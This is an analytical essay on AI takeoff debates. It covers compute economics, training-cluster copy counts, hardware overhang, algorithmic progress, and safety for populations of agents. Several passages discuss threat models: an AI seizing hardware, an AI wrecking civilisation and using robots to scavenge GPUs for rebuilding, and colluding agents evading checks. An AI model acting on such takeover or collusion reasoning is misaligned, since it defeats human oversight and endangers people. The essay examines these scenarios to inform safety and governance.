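In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI would be a range of services. One service might translate documents while another designed circuits, each doing a limited task and then stopping. Some services would develop new ones, with separate systems proposing designs, training models and testing the results. AI could then speed up its own development without any single agent rewriting itself or pursuing its own long-term goals.

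Yudkowsky had tied strong feedback to a single very capable system, but in Drexler's model feedback could be strong across the industry while every individual system remained limited. Companies do sell AI largely as a service, but the services are broader than Drexler proposed. One general model often writes code, translates and answers medical questions, and customers increasingly use it as an agent on tasks that last for hours or days.

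*Distributional AGI Safety* takes Drexler's work as a precedent for its "patchwork" hypothesis. In its example, one agent collects news and company filings for a financial report, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinator combines their work. The paper argues that a market would encourage this arrangement, because the best general model costs too much for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough.

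Yudkowsky had ruled out something very similar in 2008, comparing an AI with human-level ability in only one field to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. The abilities behind good biology research, such as forming hypotheses and planning, are also useful for many other jobs, so a system good enough to replace a biologist should be able to learn those jobs too. This is a serious problem for the patchwork hypothesis if it needs very narrow specialists, but much less of one if the specialists are general models with different tools and instructions.

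General ability could arrive suddenly even if it emerged from a network, so the number of systems does not determine the speed of takeoff. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that someone might introduce a much better way of assigning tasks, which would let existing agents do things they could not do before. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical study of agent groups, similarly finds that in its model, better routing or less noise in the messages can be enough to make a group start coordinating, with no change to any agent. In a small practical example, Cursor's new agent team did much better than its old one with the same model.

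### How many copies a training cluster can run

The economics of large models favour some of both predictions. Take a model with 200 billion active weights, meaning the weights it uses for each token, and suppose a developer trains it on 80 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token:

6 × 200 billion × 80 trillion = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 10²⁶

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. To finish in that time, the developer's cluster has to sustain about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Running the finished model takes only about two operations per weight per token, so one copy writing 50 tokens per second needs:

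2 × 200 billion × 50 = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 580,000 copies. In a month, they could generate as many tokens as the model was trained on.

The size of the model has no effect on this result. A model with twice as many weights needs twice as much compute for each copy, but it also needs a cluster twice as powerful to train it in the same time. The number of copies depends on the other quantities:

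copies = 3 × training tokens / (training time in seconds × tokens per second for each copy)

The real number would be lower. The calculation assumes that the chips do as much useful arithmetic when they generate text as when they train the model, but reading each copy's cache slows generation. On the 128-chip machine that Davies and colleagues modelled, total output was about 21 times lower with texts of 128,000 tokens than with texts of 4,000. A loss that large would leave about 28,000 copies, which is still a workforce the size of a large company.

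Yudkowsky's picture of a lone AI searching for more hardware is less likely because a developer that trains a very large model already has enough chips to run many thousands of copies of it. The first model able to replace a good AI researcher could start work as tens of thousands of researchers, without taking over anyone else's computers. Its developer might gain a sudden advantage, but it would come from many copies working together. A rival with a similar cluster could do the same as soon as it had a comparable model.

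Training a model takes a large amount of compute once, while running each additional copy takes little. Running one copy for a year takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/160,000 of the compute used to train the model. A company that wants another worker will therefore start another copy instead of training another model. This mostly holds for specialists too, since a developer can usually make one by training an existing model a little further.

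The same costs also limit the number of developers, because each new competitor has to pay for its own training run, but they don't by themselves reduce the number to one. Several companies can cover the cost if the market is large enough, and if a company releases its weights, others can run copies without paying for the training. The likely result is a few models, each with many instances. That would give some support to Yudkowsky's view if we count models, and to Hanson's if we count instances.

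### Whether the copies count as one system

Instances of one model start with the same knowledge and weaknesses. They can also learn together, because after releasing the model, a developer can collect the work of many instances, train the model on it and give the new weights to every copy.

Yudkowsky argued that AIs would struggle to share improvements, but he made an exception for AIs of one design. These might be able to exchange what they had learned, he wrote, although even they would need a special language for it. Language models can already exchange information in ordinary text, even when rival companies developed them. But text is a poor substitute for sharing weights. What one instance learns during a task is not available to the others until they receive a message or their developer updates the model.

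The instances also have different goals. Two customers might use the same model to negotiate against each other, and each copy would have its own instructions and private information. Goals can differ even within one project, as when OpenAI set groups of agents to prove opposite answers to the Navier–Stokes problem.

| Arrangement | Weights | Information | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's agents on one project | Same | Partly shared | Set by one operator |
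| Copies working for competing customers | Same | Mostly separate | Set by each customer |
| Agents from several developers in a market | Different | Mostly separate | Set by many parties |

The first arrangement is closest to Yudkowsky's single AI, and the third is closest to Hanson's economy. The case of competing customers is harder to classify. The copies they use do not act together, but they have the same tendencies, and the company that controls the model can change or withdraw all of them.

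Whether such copies count as one system depends on why someone is asking. Control of the weights matters most for the balance of power between companies, while whether the copies cooperate matters for the speed of research. *Distributional AGI Safety* expects them to cooperate more easily than people do, because they can exchange information very quickly and a single coordinator can deal with all of them directly. Sharing a base model may also reduce conflict between their aims, though it does not remove conflicts that come from their instructions.

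### Making one agent safe and making a population safe

One reader who replied to Cannell's 2023 argument against fast takeoff took Cannell to expect organisations of powerful but limited AIs, in which success would go to whoever coordinated them best. The reader thought that making such an ecosystem safe was a very different problem from giving one almost all-knowing agent a goal it could pursue as hard as possible without ruining everything. The reader also doubted that a solution for the single agent would stop an organisation of AIs with blind spots from going wrong.

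Yudkowsky focused on a single AI that improved itself. It might change its own program a billion times, and he wanted a mathematical guarantee that its values would survive every change. He did not trust testing, because an AI's behaviour while it is weak may reveal little about what it will do when it is strong. Hanson preferred law and insurance. Developers would have to show that they could pay for any harm their AIs did, as he thought owners of dangerous dogs should. Insurers would then have a reason to test the AIs and slow down risky projects. This approach works only if the harm is small enough for someone to pay for.

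A population of agents can behave badly even if each agent passes its tests. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives collusion and coordination failures as examples, and says it may be hard to decide who is responsible when thousands of agents each contribute a little. The paper compares keeping a population safe to governing a system. It proposes letting agents trade in controlled markets, with limited internet access and human checks on actions that affect the outside world. It also recommends watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone. According to *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine*, tests of individual agents would miss a change in ability that came only from better coordination.

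A developer running a very large number of copies of one model has to work on the model itself as well as set rules for the population, because a fault in the weights is present in every copy. If 580,000 copies each finished one task an hour, a fault that appeared once in a million tasks would appear about 14 times a day. Using some copies to check the others would catch fewer of these failures than one would expect from the number of checkers, since the checkers may have the same fault.

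## The charge that AI-risk writers neglect the cost of hardware

A cluster that could run 580,000 copies of a model would need at least 12,000 high-end GPUs, which cost about $27,000 each in 2023. Some critics think that people who worry about AI risk pay too little attention to where such hardware comes from, how long it takes to make and who pays for it. Cannell set out a detailed version of this criticism in two posts in April 2023. The first, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, disputed Yudkowsky's beliefs about the efficiency of the brain, and the second discussed fast takeoff. Cannell thought a takeoff within days was possible but unlikely, and complained that Yudkowsky's arguments were more philosophical than technical.

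### Cannell's argument

Cannell started from a limit on how intelligent any AI can be:

intelligence = intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules

The first factor depends on software, the second on hardware and the third on how much energy the AI can get. The same formula holds with dollars in place of joules, and the smaller of the two results is the limit. For a fast takeoff, this product would have to grow by many factors of ten in days or weeks, through better software, better chips or more chips. Cannell argued that none of these was likely to happen quickly enough.

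Better chips take months or years to reach the market, and Cannell thought manufacturers were close to the limit of how small they could make circuits. Yudkowsky expected an AI to bypass chip factories by using nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule. Cannell replied that living cells are already such machines and use close to the minimum possible energy. He argued that a computer made from cells would resemble a vat of brains, which would need little energy but take years or decades to train.

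Cannell estimated from Nvidia's revenue that the company sold a few hundred thousand high-end AI chips a year. Such chips lose their value within a few years, so he put the world's stock below one million. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, a million chips could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day.

He then used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system. By his figures, the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, which might be equivalent to 10¹⁶ ordinary operations, and it learns for about a billion seconds (32 years). That gives between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. He raised the range to 10²⁴–10²⁶ FLOP to allow for the limited memory bandwidth of GPUs.

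An AI that redesigned itself would have to train its successor, and Cannell assumed that each new level of ability would take ten times as much compute as the last. In a week, a million chips could perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a human-level system takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the next level takes 10²⁷, which is more than all the world's high-end chips could perform in a week. If a human-level system takes only 10²⁴, Cannell thought the AI might gain three levels in a week, but by his own figures the first two would take a little over a day and the third would be only about half finished when the week ended.

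Even this assumes that the AI controls all the chips and can use them efficiently as one machine. Without very efficient distributed training, Cannell expected the useful compute to be 10 to 100 times lower. He also doubted that an AI could gain much by renting or hacking computers, because it would probably need a supercomputer for its original training, and no existing computer was many orders of magnitude larger.

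For software, his main evidence was that evolution had produced similar neural circuits in several distant lineages, and that researchers had then found the same general solution. He compared this with video games, where programmers needed only a few years to learn what each new generation of hardware could do. No programmer, however clever, will get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari console. He expected some further gains and thought he had found a few factors of ten himself, but much of that improvement would be needed just to reach powerful AI.

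### Whether an efficient brain limits AI

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. The physical limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature.

Cannell estimated that the brain uses 10 watts for its 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A brain a million times more efficient would use only 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation. This is about 30 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, but a synaptic operation involves reading a stored value, multiplying by it and writing a new value, and circuits need far more than the minimum to work reliably. Cannell concluded that no conventional computer could be that efficient.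 Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might be that efficient, but he considered them far from practical. Another LessWrong writer disputed his calculation within the month.

Most of the replies accepted that the brain might be efficient and asked why that would protect anyone. One reader said that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Another compared the brain to a bird, which may use less energy per mile than a jet plane but flies more slowly and carries less. Cannell conceded that energy was not a tight limit on early human-level AI, though he thought it would be for superintelligence.

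His argument about prices is more relevant to the charge of neglecting economics. He estimated that renting the GPUs for one human-level agent would cost about $20,000 a year. Such an agent might be ten times cheaper than a programmer or researcher, but little or no cheaper than someone doing low-paid physical work. If these agents existed, companies would bid up the price of GPUs, which would remove much of the advantage at least until factories could produce more. This would slow the spread of AI workers through the economy, but it would do less to slow a developer that already owned its chips and used them for its own research.

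The brain's efficiency also supports the AI-risk writers, because if a human-level mind can run on 10 watts, present AI hardware is far from the best possible. Cannell himself calculated that a one-gigawatt power station could support 100 million minds as efficient as the brain. He expected this to require enormous progress in hardware, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky was largely about how soon it could happen.

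### Chip supply since 2023

In the discussion of his first post, Cannell said that one gigawatt would power a data centre with about a million of the GPUs then available. He expected it to cost more than $100 billion and noted that nobody could build it unless Nvidia's output grew about tenfold. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Building up to that scale took more than three years, which fits Cannell's premise that new hardware takes years to arrive, not days, although his description of what was out of reach soon became outdated.

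Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales show the same growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. These rates imply that quarterly sales in mid-2026 were about 60 times those at the start of 2023. If the world's stock grew by a similar factor from Cannell's figure, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day.

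Under his assumptions, this makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose again that a human-level system takes 10²⁶ FLOP. An AI that controlled every chip could now reach two levels above human in about two days, whereas in 2023 it could not have reached the first level in a week. The third level would take almost three weeks more. Because each level takes ten times as much computation as the last, 60 times as many chips add fewer than two levels in the same time.

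The result depends heavily on the assumption that each level costs ten times as much as the last. Cannell offered little evidence for this beyond the even larger increases in cost between successive GPT models, which reflect what OpenAI chose to spend as well as what an improvement required.

### Why one route might be enough

Several readers objected that Cannell had to rule out every route to a fast takeoff, while Yudkowsky needed only one to work. If better software, better chips and more chips each had an independent 10% chance of producing a large enough gain, the chance that at least one would do so is 27%. The chances are probably not independent, because if intelligence simply needs a lot of compute, all sudden gains are less likely. Ruling out a very large gain from any single route may also not be enough, because Cannell's own formula multiplies the factors together, so a tenfold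 gain from each of the three would make a thousandfold gain overall.

One reader challenged Cannell's premise about software with the example of Einstein. His brain used about as much computation as an average person's, yet he contributed vastly more to science. If a better arrangement of the same hardware can make that much difference, an AI might be arranged better still. Cannell accepted that some programmers are ten times as productive as others, but replied that human ability seems to level off at the top, since nobody was ten times better than Einstein. This is weak evidence about AI, because all human brains have a similar size and basic design, and a ceiling for brains need not apply to software that researchers can redesign.

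Another reader expected software to improve roughly a hundredfold over 6 to 12 months, with people and AI systems working together on each generation. Cannell agreed with much of a similar description but thought large training runs would remain important. His case is therefore much stronger against a takeoff in days than against one in months, and many people worried about AI risk would also find a takeoff in months alarming.

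### Human-level AI on a gaming card

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected human-level AI to need far less hardware than Cannell expected. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He was estimating the hardware needed to run the AI, not to train it, and he assumed that people or the AI itself had already spent a few years making its algorithms more efficient.

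Byrnes treated the brain as an upper bound on the computing power needed. He estimated that signals cross its synapses between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ times a second and counted one FLOP for each, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He expected the actual requirement to be lower, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, because programmers could write the brain's learning method directly instead of imitating its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate the transistors of a pocket calculator multiplying them. The median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his upper bound, though for a less demanding standard of ability.

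Byrnes and Cannell used similar figures for how much the brain calculates but differed much more over how much it stores. Cannell put its capacity at about 10 terabytes, which would fill about 100 high-end GPUs. Byrnes argued that the information a person has learned comes to less than 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on one gaming card. Nobody has measured the brain's storage well enough to settle this 800-fold difference.

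Byrnes also considered the objection that the first human-level AI would be so inefficient that only the largest clusters could run it. He replied that researchers run many more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, so a startup or university group might be first to find a much better algorithm. In 2025 he defended this picture at greater length, using Yudkowsky's old phrase "brain in a box in a basement".

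Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered that weaker versions of any new method would come first. He expected that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone with a much bigger cluster would train a system that could automate large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine an incomplete new method with existing language models. The history of neural networks supports this view, since they achieved little until researchers had enough compute. Byrnes could still be right about how little hardware will eventually be needed, but by then the owners of the large clusters would probably have had powerful AI for some time.

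A second critic of Byrnes argued that an AI that seized power by wrecking human civilisation would also lose the power grid and the chip factories, and might shut down within weeks. Byrnes replied that solar panels can work for 30 years and GPUs for decades, so a few robots could scavenge what they needed while the AI slowly rebuilt industry. He added that chip factories are complicated partly because companies have to make chips cheaply. An AI with no competitors, he said, could draw circuits with electron beams, a much slower method, and build millions of the machines to compensate. The critic still expected the equipment to fail before the robots could replace it. Neither had a detailed estimate of how many robots or how much time the rebuilding would take.

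### How the 2008 predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions the two men made between 2008 and 2013 against what had happened by 2023. It found five that were fairly easy to judge.

| Question | Better prediction |
|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, prove a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Would AI come before computer copies of scanned human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes |
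| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would improvements to one AI project help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would algorithms matter much more than compute? | Hanson, who doubted it |

Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Hanson expected progress to come when hardware became cheap enough for researchers to apply old methods on a larger scale. The years after 2012 went largely as Hanson had described. The post's author estimated in the discussion below it that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold from 2012 to 2020, while algorithms became 44 times more efficient on a standard image-recognition task.

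Some readers thought this was unfair to Yudkowsky. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the 2017 paper on transformers than from modern GPUs, because they would not have known how to use them. Another disputed the 44-fold figure from the opposite side, saying that gains on a single task were nothing like the general improvement in hardware.

Yudkowsky later attributed AI's need for huge compute to the limits of the people designing it rather than to anything basic in computer science. He may be right, since his guess about desktop computers concerned the best program that could exist, and nobody has shown that such a program is impossible. But the scoring seems right about the speed of a takeoff, which depends on how researchers, human or artificial, find better programs. Until 2023 they found them mainly with the help of much more compute.

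### How much recent progress came from algorithms

The evidence since 2023 is more favourable to Yudkowsky. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests of AI ability on a single scale, which allows comparison of models that never took the same test. It then separates the gains due to more training compute from those due to better software. The result, as Epoch AI reports it, is that reaching a given level of ability takes about six times less training compute each year.

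MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year. It tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, to measure how quickly later developers can match an earlier achievement. A LessWrong reader objected that the result came mainly from a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could beat them on efficiency without much new progress.

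If these rates stayed constant, software alone would take the following times to produce the hundredfold to millionfold improvement that Yudkowsky had in mind.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Time for 100-fold | Time for a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Earlier study of 2012–2023, cited by MIRI | 4.2 years | 12.6 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years | 7.7 years |
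| 16 times | MIRI, low estimate | 1.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, high estimate | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |

Even the fastest of these rates is far too slow for a takeoff in days. At a sixfold gain per year, research would have to speed up more than 130-fold to produce a hundredfold gain in a week. A tenfold speedup would produce it in about three months. The measurements therefore support Cannell's doubts about very sudden gains, but they don't rule out a slower takeoff, and they show no sign that software is near its limit.

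Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in AI capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Discussing the announcement in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN noted that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

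IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparisons of models. The prediction score measures error in predicting text, so lower is better. The ability score is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Prediction score | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predicted text about equally well, yet their ability rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than any of them but less able than o1 or o3. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, but the table still weakens Cannell's premise that a system's ability is a predictable function of the compute used to train it.

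Kaplan's figure fits another of Cannell's estimates very well. In 2023 Cannell expected a human-level system to take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and models trained within that range now do a lot of skilled programming and research. But his low estimate weakens his argument from scarce chips. If the world's chips can perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day, one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all of them for about half an hour.

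Not all algorithmic gains are independent of hardware, either. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that "algorithmic progress" usually includes better training data. Some of the best algorithms are also useful mainly to developers with a lot of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that transformers' advantage over the networks they replaced grows with model size, so they were less useful to anyone with only a few chips.

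Researchers also need chips to discover which algorithms work. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to algorithms but lists compute for experiments among the things that produce them. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a takeoff from software alone, so their model cannot be evidence against one.

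The companies acknowledge this dependence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that algorithms contributed much to recent gains but that compute was still an important basis for AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. OpenAI said its initial training improved sharply in 2026 mainly because of long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly because of automation, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also warned that AI researchers could produce a rapid series of basic advances as soon as 2027, because people have often overlooked simple ideas for years. If he is right, Cannell's claim that large, sudden software gains are unlikely will soon face its first serious test.

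Between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026, sales of computing power grew about 60-fold, and a sixfold yearly gain in software efficiency would compound to about 500-fold. Together, these give a 30,000-fold increase in what a quarter's worth of new chips could train. This figure is rough, because both rates are estimates and the efficiency rate may not hold over such a wide range. Still, it shows that gains of more than 10,000-fold can arrive within a few years without a sudden breakthrough or an AI that takes over other people's computers.

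### What Yudkowsky wrote about chips

Whether Yudkowsky neglected hardware is easiest to judge from his longest technical work on takeoff, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). It uses the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942, as an analogy for takeoff. Each splitting atom released neutrons that could split other atoms, and the reaction grew if each neutron led on average to more than one new neutron. The average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached an average of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

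Yudkowsky's fast takeoff depended on gains that a self-improving AI could reinvest immediately. He wrote that building chip factories was so slow that an AI would do it only if every other way of improving itself had stopped working. He therefore agreed with Cannell's first premise ten years before Cannell stated it.

He also described a case in which the feedback fails. In this "fizzle", each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, faster chips achieve little, and Intel has no economic reason to build new factories. He considered the case that came true, in which a large organisation develops AI on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning, but found it hard to analyse because he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms.

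The paper contains no estimate of how many suitable chips existed, what they cost or how much compute it would take to train a human-level AI. Cannell's complaint is fair on that point, since these figures determine how far an AI could get by taking over existing hardware. But Yudkowsky did consider how long chips take to make, and his main mistake was underestimating how much compute powerful AI would require.

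The charge fits later AI-risk writers less well. Byrnes based his estimates on operations per second and bits of memory. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the study of falling compute requirements. By 2023, Yudkowsky himself had called for an international ban on very large GPU clusters, which would make little sense if he thought hardware unimportant. Cannell's posts have weaknesses similar to those he criticised. Within days of each other, he published two estimates of Nvidia's yearly output of high-end chips, "less than 100k" and "a few 100k".

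### The argument about hardware overhang

Yudkowsky's AI would have plenty of existing computers to run on, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of hardware overhang about how fast to develop AI. Some argued that developers should advance quickly while chips were scarce. The smartest AI would then need almost all the available hardware, they reasoned, so no single discovery could suddenly lead to thousands of fast copies, and society would have time to adapt. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for moving fast.

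Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, they argue that an AI that needed a large share of the world's compute might still be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs. These improvements could soon lead to a thousand AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. To show that there is room for such gains, they point out that a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

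They add that the end of training can by itself create an overhang, because it frees the chips to run many copies. This is their strongest point, and the estimate of 580,000 copies supports it. Their claim that AI could run thousands of times faster has much weaker support, because spare chips provide extra copies far more easily than extra speed.

They also note that Altman undermined his own argument by going on to build far more hardware. Byrnes thought the argument was weak anyway, because if human-level AI can run on a gaming card, the overhang already exists and hurrying cannot prevent it. Cannell's view implies a smaller overhang, but one that grows as companies build more data centres and find more efficient algorithms.

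That growth makes it harder to control AI by controlling chips. backslashN worried that some proposed agreements rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to train dangerous models, which becomes harder as the necessary clusters shrink. McCandlish said that Anthropic had been recommending since June 2026 that regulators lower the threshold for covering a model from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a change he thought might affect Anthropic more than most developers. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, in about 15 months developers could match today's 10²⁶-FLOP models while staying below the new threshold.
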